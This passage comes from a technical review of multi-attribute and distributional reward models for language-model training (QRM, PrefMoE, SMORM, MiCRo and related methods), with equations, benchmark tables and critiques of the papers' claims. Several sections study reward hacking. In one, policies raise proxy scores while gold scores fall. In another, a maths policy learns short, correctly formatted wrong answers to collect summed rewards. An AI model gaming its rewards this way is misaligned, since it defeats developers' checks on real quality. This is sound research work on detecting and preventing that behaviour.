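QRM learns how much ratings vary among answers that the backbone represents similarly. The spread may therefore reflect real differences in quality that the backbone doesn't capture, rather than disagreement between people. Many of the training answers have only one rating per attribute, from one person or from GPT-4. Dorka proposes training on several people's conflicting ratings of the same answer as a next step.

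### What the gate does to the spread

The gate gives attribute $m$ a weight $g_m$, and QRM combines the attributes one quantile at a time:

$$Q_{\text{mix}}(\tau) = \sum_{m} g_m\, Q_m(\tau)$$

The average of this combined distribution is the answer's ordinary score. Dorka trained the gate on that score with the Bradley-Terry loss, as in ArmoRM.

Dorka calls the result a mixture and argues that conflicting preferences can appear in it as separate peaks. But averaging quantiles tends to remove such peaks. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) illustrates this with two bell curves centred on 1 and 3, with standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.5 respectively. A true mixture keeps both peaks, while averaging the quantiles with equal weights gives a single peak at 2, where few values from either curve lie.

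Averaging two distributions' quantiles gives the same mean as mixing the distributions, but less spread, because it leaves out the distance between their centres, as *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains. In QRM, an answer that is clearly helpful and clearly unsafe can therefore look like one that is reliably mediocre. Disagreement within a single attribute can still show in the final distribution, but conflict between attributes mostly disappears, so a user would have to look at the attributes separately to see it.

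### Same average, different risk

Two answers with the same average score can carry different risks. Suppose answer A always scores 0.5, while answer B scores 0.1 half the time and 0.9 the other half. A policy trained on the average has no reason to prefer either. Dorka proposes a reward that penalises low scores more heavily:

$$U = \mathbb{E}\big[-e^{-\lambda r}\big]$$

Here $r$ is a score drawn from the distribution, and a larger $\lambda$ means more caution. With $\lambda = 5$, A gets $-e^{-2.5}$, or −0.08. B gets the average of $-e^{-0.5}$ and $-e^{-4.5}$, which is −0.31, so A ranks higher. At this setting, B is worth only as much as an answer certain to score 0.235. With $\lambda = 1$, the equivalent score is 0.42, much closer to B's average.

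To test this reward, Dorka trained two policies from Llama 3 8B on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. One maximised the average score and the other the cautious reward. By the end of training, the cautious policy scored higher at the five lowest quantiles, from 0.05 to 0.25, and the two policies had similar averages.

Dorka concludes that the cautious policy gives fewer very bad answers. But QRM estimated those quantiles after the policy had trained to raise them. The experiment shows that the policy learned to raise QRM's estimates without losing average score. People or an unrelated reward model would need to judge the policy's worst answers to determine whether they improved.

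There is some independent evidence on whether predicted spread tracks disagreement among annotators, though not for QRM itself. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined pairs of answers that several people had compared or rated. Annotators' preferences clearly diverged in 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% of those in another dataset, MultiPref. Most of the disagreements came from matters of taste, such as length and format, or from vague prompts, so they were not simply mistakes.

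The researchers trained reward models to predict a distribution, using every annotator's label, and tested whether the models could tell disputed pairs from agreed ones. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random disputed pair as more disputed than a random agreed one, so guessing scores 0.5. Single-score models, where a small gap between two scores was taken as the sign of a dispute, got between 0.40 and 0.49. The distributional models got between 0.55 and 0.65. Predicted spread therefore carries some information about disagreement, but the signal is weak even for models that learned from several people's labels.

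### QRM on benchmarks

On RewardBench's four main sections, QRM scored 91.2 and ArmoRM 90.8. QRM scored 1.7 points higher on Chat Hard and 1.1 lower on Safety. Dorka suspects that quantiles handle conflicting labels better, but retraining the gate could easily produce a difference of 0.4 points.

A later version did much better by starting from a stronger model. Dorka used Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 as the backbone and replaced the 19 attributes with HelpSteer2's five. In September 2025 the new model was third on the RewardBench leaderboard, its backbone fourth and ArmoRM 24th, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). On *RewardBench 2* the new model scored 76.7 and its backbone 75.3, so most of its accuracy came from the single-score backbone, and the extra information about attributes did not lower its overall score.

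### PrefMoE: experts for conflicting judgements of movement

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixture of experts to train controllers for simulated robots. People watch two short clips of movement and say which is better, or that the clips are equally good. The reward model scores every moment of each clip, adds up the scores and predicts people's choices with the Bradley-Terry model.

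Annotators often disagree about such clips, and the same person may answer differently on another day. A single reward model has to average these judgements. Yuan and colleagues wanted different experts to learn different standards.

They started from an earlier reward model, *PrefMMT* (2024). It processes the robot's states, such as its position, separately from its actions, and then a joint encoder relates the two. A smooth, curving motion may be better when the robot is carrying something fragile, for example, while a direct path is fine for a sturdy object. PrefMoE replaces the joint encoder with four experts of the same design, each with its own parameters. A router reads a summary of the whole clip $\sigma$ and gives each expert a weight. The clip's score is

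$$\rho(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\sigma)\,\rho_k(\sigma)$$

where $\rho_k$ is expert $k$'s score and the weights $g_k$ add up to one.

Routers of this kind tend to settle on one expert. Yuan and colleagues report that this happened within 1,000 passes through the data unless they added a penalty for uneven use:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}} = \sum_{k=1}^{4}\Big(\bar g_k - \tfrac14\Big)^2$$

Here $\bar g_k$ is expert $k$'s average weight over a batch of clips. Average weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.27, while equal averages give zero. The penalty is also zero if every clip gets four equal weights, so it keeps all the experts in use without forcing them to learn different things.

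Unlike ArmoRM's gate, PrefMoE's router takes the clip it is scoring as input, so the two clips in a pair can get different weights. For example, two experts might give clip A scores of 10 and 4, and clip B scores of 11 and 5. Both experts score B higher, but if the weights are (0.8, 0.2) for A and (0.2, 0.8) for B, A wins by 8.8 to 6.2. The weights can therefore decide the comparison, and one expert's score no longer trades off against another's at a fixed rate.

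The router also gets no information about who is judging, so PrefMoE makes the same prediction for two people who disagree about a pair of clips. It can learn that different standards apply to different kinds of clips, but modelling people with opposite tastes is closer to the aim of MiCRo and other mixtures fitted to groups that disagree.

### Results on control tasks

Yuan and colleagues tested PrefMoE on 13 tasks. For eight of them, which involve walking, hopping or finding a way through a maze, they used labels that 100 crowdworkers had supplied through *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting human feedback. The five manipulation tasks, such as opening a door, used labels from ten annotators. In each case, a controller learned from the reward model's scores, and the table shows how well it then did the task:

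| Tasks | Simple model that scores each moment separately | PrefMMT | PrefMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (six tasks, normalised score) | 60.7 | 77.4 | 83.5 |
| Mazes (two tasks, normalised score) | 25.6 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Manipulation (five tasks, % success) | 62.7 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

The locomotion figure for PrefMoE is the average of its six published scores; the paper gives 84.3 as the average. On manipulation, PrefMoE barely beat PrefMMT overall and did worse at opening a door, with 74.7% success against 80.8%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that extra experts help little when annotators all look for the same thing. They also cite the medium-sized maze as a case where PrefMMT did better, but their table shows PrefMoE ahead, 65.1 to 60.4.

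A test that varied the number of annotators but kept the number of comparisons the same supports their explanation better. With ten annotators, PrefMoE and PrefMMT did about equally well. With 100, PrefMMT's score fell sharply while PrefMoE's hardly changed.

PrefMoE was also less affected by wrong labels than PrefMMT. When the researchers reversed an additional 30% of the choices at random, PrefMoE kept 88% of its locomotion score and PrefMMT kept 74%. Random errors don't follow a consistent standard that an expert could learn, so this result suggests that PrefMoE benefits partly from averaging several models, as an ensemble does. Testing an ensemble of four equally weighted PrefMMT encoders would help separate the effect of averaging from that of experts learning different standards, but the paper doesn't include this test.

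There is also little evidence about what each expert learned. Yuan and colleagues write that, for the hopping robot, one expert appears to focus on a stable gait and another on moving forward. They report no test of this, such as comparing each expert's scores with measurements of stability and speed.

### Which trade-offs a person can read

Of the three, only QRM has a trade-off that a person can read, because it has both named attributes and visible weights, though a head's name doesn't prove what the head measures. PrefMoE shows its weights but doesn't name what they apply to, while DMoERM names its parts but has no weights for them. In QRM, as in ArmoRM, the difference between two answers' average scores splits exactly into one part for each attribute, and so does the difference at each of the 19 quantiles.

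If a developer trains a policy with the cautious reward, that reward can't be split into separate contributions from helpfulness, correctness and the other attributes, because the exponential applies to the combined score. Even with the ordinary score, reading the trade-off takes some effort, because the example code that Dorka published with the 27B model retrieves the average score and the quantiles of the total, but not the weights on the five attributes.

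## SMORM: training one overall score and several attribute scores together

QRM's 27B version got most of its accuracy from the single-score model underneath it. Single-score models tend to be stronger because developers can collect comparisons far more easily than attribute ratings. SMORM (Joint Single and Multi-Objective Reward Model), from July 2025, learns from both kinds of data at once. One head learns an overall score from comparisons, other heads learn attribute scores from ratings, and both train the backbone that the heads share. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) claim that the comparisons make the attribute scores more accurate and the ratings make the overall score harder to hack. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

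### The shortage of ratings

HelpSteer2 has human ratings for about 20,000 answers, while UltraFeedback has GPT-4's ratings for about 240,000. Zhang and colleagues trained attribute-only reward models on each dataset, starting from two open language models, Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B. On RewardBench's four main sections, the Gemma model averaged 55.8 with HelpSteer2 and 50.6 with UltraFeedback, where random scores would give 50. They cite the Gemma result as evidence in favor of human ratings, but the Mistral model did better with UltraFeedback (76.3) than with HelpSteer2 (66.0).

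Single-score models trained on just 40,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data, did better than the HelpSteer2 models. The single-score models averaged 64.2 with Gemma and 68.5 with Mistral.

Training one model of each kind and averaging their scores doubles the computing needed to score an answer, and the weaker model can make the average less reliable than the stronger model's score alone.

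### Two losses for one backbone

SMORM's backbone turns a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into a list of numbers $f_\theta(x,y)$. The overall head has weights $w_S$ and the attribute heads have weights $w_M$. Training minimises the sum of two familiar losses:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{comparisons}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(w_S^\top f_\theta(x,y_c)-w_S^\top f_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{ratings}}\big\lVert w_M^\top f_\theta(x,y)-r\big\rVert_2^2$$

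The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss for a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. The second is the squared error that HelpSteer2 and ArmoRM use. The comparisons and the ratings can come from different prompts, so nobody has to rate the answers in the comparison data.

Fitting one head in ArmoRM could not affect another because the backbone was frozen. SMORM's training updates $f_\theta$ to reduce errors in predicted correctness, which also changes the input to the overall head.

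A user can score answers in three ways. SMORM-F uses only the overall head, SMORM-L takes the plain average of the attribute scores, and SMORM-M averages the two kinds of score. The table shows two invented answers, with attribute scores in HelpSteer2's order (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity):

| Answer | Attribute scores | SMORM-F | SMORM-L | SMORM-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
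| A: accurate and brief | 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.15 |
| B: less accurate and wordy | 3, 3, 4, 2, 3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.75 |

SMORM-L ranks B higher because it takes a plain average, which rewards verbosity as much as correctness. Nvidia's weights, which penalize verbosity, would put A ahead, 7.75 to 6.05. SMORM-F ranks A first, but the attribute scores play no part in its total, so they can't explain the ranking the way ArmoRM's weighted sum can.

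### What comparisons do for the attribute scores

The attribute heads became more accurate in all four of the main comparisons:

| Language model | Comparisons and ratings | RewardBench, ratings alone | RewardBench, SMORM-L | RM-Bench, ratings alone | RM-Bench, SMORM-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 and UltraFeedback | 50.6 | 63.6 | 50.2 | 55.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 and HelpSteer2 | 55.8 | 65.4 | 51.8 | 54.1 |
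| Mistral 7B | 400,000 and UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 80.7 | 57.2 | 62.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 and HelpSteer2 | 66.0 | 79.9 | 52.0 | 64.4 |

In the last row, nearly all of the RewardBench gain came from Chat, which rose from 71.8 to 94.4, and Safety, which rose from 54.3 to 83.6. Chat Hard and Reasoning each rose by 1.7 points.

SMORM was trained on 40,000 or 400,000 comparisons that the ratings-only models did not have, so these gains may reflect the extra data as well as joint training. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which they derived comparisons from the ratings themselves and trained Llama 3.2 3B on both. SMORM-L scored 56.8 with HelpSteer2 and 56.3 with UltraFeedback, while the ratings-only models scored 51.3 and 50.0. The second loss therefore helps even without new labels, though all four models were weak.

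The highest scores came from adding a gate like ArmoRM's, which Zhang and colleagues trained on the comparisons:

| Model | Rated examples | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 340B | 20,000 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 | 92.0 |
| SMORM with a gate, 8B | 20,000 | 94.7 | 85.1 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 90.4 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 585,400 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 90.5 | 97.3 | 90.4 |
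| SMORM with a gate, 7B | 20,000 | 95.0 | 80.5 | 91.6 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| HelpSteer2, 70B | 20,000 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 88.8 |

The preprint lists the 340B model's results one column out of place, with its average of 92.0 under Chat and its Reasoning score of 93.7 as the average. The first row corrects this. ArmoRM's own paper reports a higher Safety score for ArmoRM than the preprint does, which would raise its average to 90.8.

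The 8B SMORM matches ArmoRM with about a sixteenth of the data, counting the comparisons that trained each gate. But it started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a newer model than ArmoRM's Llama 3 8B. It used the 80,000 comparisons that Skywork's developers had selected for their own reward models. SMORM's attribute heads and gate did not improve on the 93.1 scored by Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a single-score model that those developers trained on the same comparisons, starting from the same Llama model.

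For the 7B model, the gate raised the attribute heads' score from 79.9 to 89.0, almost as large a gain as joint training had produced. The gate also assigns a weight to each of HelpSteer2's five attributes, which again gives people a trade-off they can inspect, but Zhang and colleagues don't report those weights.

### What the theorems guarantee

SMORM-F turned out to train policies about as well as SMORM-M, even though it ignores the attribute heads. Zhang and colleagues offer their first theorem as an explanation. Write $r_S$ for the overall score and $r_1,\dots,r_K$ for the attribute scores. Under certain conditions, there are constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$ such that, for every answer,

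$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y) \;\ge\; c\,r_S(x,y)-\varepsilon$$

A higher overall score thus guarantees a higher minimum for the attribute average, but the average itself may be lower. Suppose $c = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$. An answer with an overall score of 4 must average at least 1 on the attributes, and an answer with an overall score of 2 must average at least 0. Actual averages of 1.2 and 2.5, respectively, would satisfy the theorem, even though the answer with the lower overall score has the higher attribute average.

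In the proof, $c$ is the chosen answers' average lead on the attribute scores divided by their average lead on the overall score. If they lead by 0.3 and 1.5, $c$ is 0.2. The theorem assumes that the first lead is not negative, meaning that the attribute heads, on average, already agree with people's choices. The slack $\varepsilon$ has to cover the worst case for everything in the attribute scores that is unrelated to the overall score. Zhang and colleagues don't estimate $\varepsilon$, and if it is larger than the usual spread of scores, the guarantee is too loose to be useful.

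The proof also takes the backbone as given. The same bound would hold for two sets of heads fitted to a frozen backbone, so the proof can't explain why training the backbone on both losses should help.

The second theorem addresses that. It states that, with enough data, joint training gives both kinds of head a smaller error than training either alone. The reasoning is that ratings and comparisons both carry information about the best backbone, so using both reduces the random error in estimating it. This assumes that one backbone is best for both tasks. If the tasks need different features, joint training could make a head worse. In a test of different weights on the two losses, joint training usually helped. But when the ratings loss had ten times the usual weight, the overall head did slightly worse than an ordinary single-score model. When that loss had a hundredth of the usual weight,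 the attribute heads did slightly worse than heads trained on ratings alone.

### Two other defences against reward hacking

Zhang and colleagues compared SMORM with two earlier reward models that also add a second head to the backbone, though neither needs attribute ratings.

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives its reward model a quality head and a length head, and trains the sum of their scores to predict people's choices. An extra loss, $|\rho(r_Q, L)| - \rho(r_L, L)$, pushes the quality score $r_Q$ towards zero correlation with the answer's length $L$ and the length score $r_L$ towards perfect correlation with it. Another loss keeps the two heads' weights at right angles. *ODIN* then discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality score alone.

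This cut one measure of rank correlation with length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. When people had preferred the shorter answer, though, the quality head still scored the longer one higher more often than not. It matched their choice 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3% for an ordinary reward model.

GRM (Generalizable Reward Model), introduced in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024), addresses a different problem. A new reward head starts with random weights, and training it can damage what the backbone learned from ordinary text. GRM therefore keeps the original head that predicts the next word and continues training it alongside the reward head, giving its loss a weight of 0.01 or less. In the simplest version, this text head learns to make the chosen answers more likely.

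The results support the diagnosis. With only 8,000 training comparisons, an ordinary reward model scored 65.1 on HHH-Alignment, a set of comparisons unlike its training data. A model with a frozen backbone scored 68.8, and GRM scored 71.9.

GRM also compares better with SMORM-F than Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest. For Mistral 7B trained on 40,000 comparisons, they list RewardBench averages of 74.9 to 76.4 for four versions of GRM, below SMORM-F's 77.8, and credit the baseline figures to the GRM paper. But in that paper, Yang and colleagues report 77.8 to 78.6 for those versions, so SMORM-F would at best tie with the lowest-scoring one.

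### The reward hacking experiments

Like Quan with DMoERM, Zhang and colleagues used a separate reward model, called the gold model, to check the policy's answers. It was the same one Yang and colleagues used, with 7 billion parameters and trained on all of Unified-Feedback. The reward model under test, called the proxy, guided a Gemma 2B policy. As before, a gold score that falls while the proxy score rises is a sign of reward hacking.

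They trained policies with PPO on 20,000 prompts from Unified-Feedback, without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. They also tested best-of-n sampling with up to 405 answers per prompt. The proxy reward models were trained on Unified-Feedback in one setting, so the prompts were similar to their training data, and on Skywork's comparisons in the other, so the prompts were unlike it. In both settings, SMORM was also trained on ratings from HelpSteer2.

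With familiar prompts, PPO on an ordinary single score raised the gold score slowly and then lowered it. GRM's gold score rose faster, but it fell later too. The gold scores for SMORM-F and SMORM-M rose throughout. With unfamiliar prompts and proxies built on Gemma 2B, the gold scores changed as follows:

| Test | GRM | ODIN | Two separate models, averaged | SMORM-F and SMORM-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
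| PPO | Rose | Fell | Rose steadily | Rose most |
| Best-of-n | Fell as n grew | Rose modestly | Rose, but less than with an ordinary single score | Rose most |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attribute scores reduce reward hacking, but the pair of separate models in the table, which also used attribute scores, did worse in best-of-n sampling than a single score without them. SMORM's advantage seems to come more from the ratings' effect on a shared backbone than from adding attribute scores to the reward. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a policy on the attribute heads alone, which would have tested the attribute scores directly.

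They also present unfamiliar prompts as the harder test. But when the proxies were built on Mistral 7B, neither the ordinary single score nor GRM showed clear hacking on those prompts, although SMORM still reached higher gold scores. The two settings also differ in the amount of data, since the Skywork data contained 80,000 comparisons and the Unified-Feedback sample contained 20,000.

Another puzzle is that GRM's gold scores kept rising in Yang and colleagues' own experiments. They had the gold model label the comparisons used to train the proxies, so each proxy learned to imitate the gold model. Zhang and colleagues don't mention this step, which may explain the difference.

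As in Quan's tests, the main reason for caution is that the gold model, itself a single-score reward model, may share the proxies' faults, such as scoring longer responses higher. A rising gold score would not reveal those faults.

As a second check, GPT-4o compared answers to 500 prompts from policies trained with different reward models. It chose the SMORM-F policy's answers over the ordinary single-score policy's 71% to 76% of the time, and over the GRM policy's 66% to 70% of the time. But GPT-4o was instructed to reward detail, and the comparison didn't control for length. No people judged the answers, so SMORM has not been shown to reduce reward hacking by human standards.

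### Using the attribute heads as a monitor

The attribute scores can be useful even when they aren't part of the reward. Zhang and colleagues used SMORM's attribute heads to monitor a policy while it trained on an ordinary single score. Complexity and verbosity rose while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell, so a developer watching the scores would have seen what kind of reward hacking was under way. When the policy trained on SMORM-F, all five scores rose, but this is weaker evidence because the attribute heads share a backbone with the reward the policy was trained to raise.

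A monitor like this works only if each head measures the attribute it is named after. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence in an appendix, where they compare heads trained on HelpSteer2 alone with heads trained jointly. The table shows how much higher, on average, each head scored the correct answer than the wrong one in RM-Bench, in normalised units. A negative number means the wrong answer scored higher on average.

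| Head | Same style: ratings alone | Same style: joint | Correct answer more detailed: ratings alone | Correct answer more detailed: joint | Wrong answer more detailed: ratings alone | Wrong answer more detailed: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.08 | 0.43 | −0.11 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Correctness | 0.00 | 0.43 | −0.32 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Coherence | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.34 | −0.28 | 0.25 |
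| Complexity | 0.17 | −0.02 | 0.90 | 0.26 | −0.56 | −0.30 |
| Verbosity | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.30 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

The correctness head trained on ratings alone did not detect errors when the answers matched in style, and it scored the less detailed answer higher. After joint training, it scored correct answers higher than incorrect ones by about the same margin whatever the style. This is an improvement, but the helpfulness head showed an equal margin when the styles matched, so the two heads remain hard to tell apart.

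The verbosity head has the opposite problem. After joint training, it gave the more detailed answer a lower verbosity score, whether that answer was right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues may have reversed the sign of this attribute, but they don't mention doing so. If they didn't, training on comparisons has made the head measure the opposite of verbosity, and it would mislead a developer who used it to detect padding.

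### When a policy trains on the sum

Zhang and colleagues expected attribute scores to help because a policy would have to do well on every attribute at once, but summing the scores doesn't require this. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. In five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had learned to write short, correctly formatted, wrong answers, which earn two of the three points. Better attribute heads would not have prevented this, because each reward already measured what it was meant to measure.

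Lowering the weight of the easy reward doesn't reliably help either. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on correctness plus a bonus for answers under 200 tokens. When trained on correctness alone, the model solved 63% of test problems in at least one of four attempts. With equal weights it solved 22%. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for the length bonus, it solved 21%, and its answers averaged nine tokens.

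The training algorithm, GRPO, helps explain why the weight mattered so little. It compares several answers to the same prompt and divides each reward's difference from the group's average by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose none of eight answers is correct and two are short. If brevity adds 0.5 to the reward, each short answer scores 0.375 above the group's average, and the standard deviation is 0.217. If brevity adds 0.1, both figures are a fifth as large, so the short answers get the same boost of 1.73. When Li and colleagues rewarded brevity only in correct answers, the model solved 58% of problems, and its answers were 44% shorter than with correctness alone.

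SMORM-F, unlike SMORM-M, avoids this problem because its policy trains on a single learned score. Learned attribute scores may also be less exposed to it than these rule-based rewards. Yuan and colleagues also trained policies on the sum of ArmoRM's helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores, and all three rose together. Adjusting the weights during training to favour whichever score lagged raised Qwen3-4B's average only from 78.9 to 79.5, with ArmoRM itself as the judge. When scores move together, a policy has little room to raise one at the expense of another. The scores are also a weak check on each other, because an answer that wrongly gets a high score from one of these heads will probably get one from the other two.

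## MiCRo: finding several preferences in plain comparisons

ArmoRM, DMoERM, QRM and SMORM all need labels for each quality they score, so someone has to decide in advance which qualities matter. Ordinary comparisons don't require that decision, and they may already mix several different preferences. PrefMoE tries to separate such preferences in judgements of robot movement, and MiCRo, from May 2025, does the same for judgements of language models' answers. MiCRo learns several unnamed scores from comparisons, then uses a few labelled examples to learn which score suits which request.

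### What a comparison leaves out

A rater's choice can depend on information that the reward model never receives, such as who the rater is. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this hidden context. Pooling Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons also creates hidden context, because the pooled records don't show which of the two goals the rater had in mind.

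They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the alternatives. Borda count doesn't account for how much each person cares. In their example, a chatbot advises students, mostly from high-income families, on paying for college. Suppose 80% of users value general advice at 1 and information about the Pell Grant for low-income students at 0. The other 20% value the grant information at 10 and the general advice at 0. General advice wins 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher, although the grant information has the higher average value (2.0 against 0.8). *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains that this average can't be learned from anonymous choices.

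Siththaranjan and colleagues addressed this by predicting a distribution of scores for each answer, as QRM did later, but a distribution doesn't separate the people or goals behind conflicting preferences.

### RPR: the same answers under different criteria

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, write out the missing context. In their dataset, RPR (Reasonable Preference Reversal), each pair of answers comes with two criteria that favor opposite answers. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first answer covers nutrition and history, and the second covers sales and supply chains. The first should rank higher if the criterion is verified nutritional and historical facts, and the second if it is the effect on the food industry.

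A reward model that ignores the criterion can get only about half of these comparisons right, and every model Pitis and colleagues tested scored about 50% without it. With the criterion added to the prompt, two ordinary reward models scored 87% and 88%, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 90%. A 7-billion-parameter reward model that they fine-tuned on RPR scored 98.5%.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the RPR dataset, and Pitis and colleagues acknowledged that the comparisons would be rather easy for anyone who knew the criterion. People agreed with 97% of the labels in a check of 100 examples. RPR therefore tests whether a reward model adjusts its scores to a stated criterion, not whether it can pick up the tastes of real users, who may not state them.

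### Earlier ways to separate preferences

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) sorts raters into groups. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the model that best predicts all of that rater's choices. It then retrains each model on the choices of its assigned raters and repeats both steps, a procedure called expectation-maximisation. In a test with 60 simulated raters from two groups, the procedure sorted every rater correctly after four rounds. The method then trains the policy on the reward of whichever group is currently worst off.

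Their results show why a minority needs this protection. A single reward model predicted the minority's choices with 70% accuracy when the groups were equal in size, but only 42% when the majority was ten times as large. The method needs a record of which rater made each comparison, but pooled datasets often leave that out.

HyRe (Hypothesis Reweighting) can be trained without a record of who made each comparison. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, put 100 heads on one backbone and trained them all on the same data. They added the output of a fixed random network to each head, which helps to keep the heads different. A new user labels a few pairs, and each head gets a weight proportional to $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the number of those pairs it got wrong. If there were only two heads, with one and three mistakes, they would get 88%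 and 12% of the weight.

On RewardBench, a reward model with 2 billion parameters scored 88.4. A plain average of heads built on it scored 87.1, and reweighting them with ten labelled pairs from each of the benchmark's datasets raised this to 89.7. But reweighting can only produce preferences that some combination of the heads can represent. On Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, reweighting with HyRe reached 57.7%, while fine-tuning on harmlessness data reached 73.3%.

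Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, build their heads without training. For each comparison, they subtract the backbone's output for the rejected answer from its output for the chosen one. Principal component analysis then finds the perpendicular directions in which these differences vary most, and each direction becomes a head. The method doesn't determine which end of a direction is better, so a user has to consider both.

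On RPR's humour comparisons, the best of 100 such heads on a 2-billion-parameter backbone was right 96% of the time, compared with 69% for an ordinary trained head. But Luo and colleagues picked that head by its test score, which inflates the 96% figure. Across five RPR categories combined, the best component on an 8-billion-parameter backbone scored 83.9%, slightly below the 85.3% of an ordinary trained head.

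### A mixture of Bradley-Terry models

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, assume that each comparison comes from one of $K$ groups and that each group follows its own Bradley-Terry model. Nobody labels the groups, which could be kinds of people or kinds of goal. The chance that a person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,A)-r_k(x,B)\big)$$

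Here $r_k$ is the score from head $k$, and the gate's weight $g_k(x)$ is the estimated share of group $k$ among the comparisons for prompt $x$.

ArmoRM blends its scores and then applies the logistic function, while MiCRo applies the logistic function to each head and blends the resulting probabilities. Suppose two heads have equal weights, and one scores A 6 points higher while the other scores B 2 points higher. Blending the scores gives A a lead of 2 points, or an 88% chance of being preferred. Blending the probabilities gives the average of 99.8% and 11.9%, which is about 56%. The lower figure is right if half of the raters nearly always choose A and most of the others choose B.

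A user can see how much each head adds to the 56%. But the formula only predicts the outcome of a comparison and doesn't score either answer on its own.

For each training comparison $i$, write $\Delta_{k,i}$ for the chosen answer's lead according to head $k$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(x_i)\,\sigma(\Delta_{k,i}) \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k(x_i)\log g_k(x_i)$$

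The first part is small when the mixture gives the observed choices high probabilities, and it allows the heads to disagree. Suppose two equally weighted heads assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.02 to an observed choice. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss would push the second head's score gap towards that choice with a gradient of 0.98. With the mixture, the gradient is only 0.02 because the first head already gives the choice a high probability. The competitive error measure that Jacobs and colleagues used in 1991 had a similar effect.

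The second part of the loss favours even weights, to keep one head from getting most of the weight. Shen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5. With two heads, moving the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) then adds 0.18 to the loss. The total loss still falls if the heads give the observed choice probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, because the first part falls by 0.41. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the first part falls by only 0.15, so the total loss would rise and the weights stay closer to even.

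MiCRo's penalty applies to each prompt separately, whereas PrefMoE's applies to average weights, so MiCRo's discourages the gate from strongly favouring one head on any single prompt. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, later found that MiCRo's gate weights were almost uniform and its experts barely differed.

Shen and colleagues trained linear heads and a small gate on a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model that Yang and colleagues had built with their GRM method. They made their main training data from HelpSteer2's ratings, with separate comparisons for each attribute. For verbosity, for example, the chosen answer was the one with the higher verbosity rating. They dropped pairs on which all the attributes agreed and pooled the other 23,500 comparisons without the attribute names. They prepared 5,800 comparisons from RPR in a similar way. A long, unhelpful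 answer could therefore be chosen in one record and rejected in another. The method is meant for plain comparisons, which may not contain such clear conflicts.

### Which errors a mixture can avoid

Shen and colleagues justify the mixture with a theorem. Suppose every group makes up at least a share $\rho$ of the comparisons for every prompt. Then the average loss of any single Bradley-Terry model, whatever its scores $r$, satisfies

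$$\mathcal{L}(r) \;\ge\; 2\rho K\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_k(\bar p_k(x))\big] + H$$

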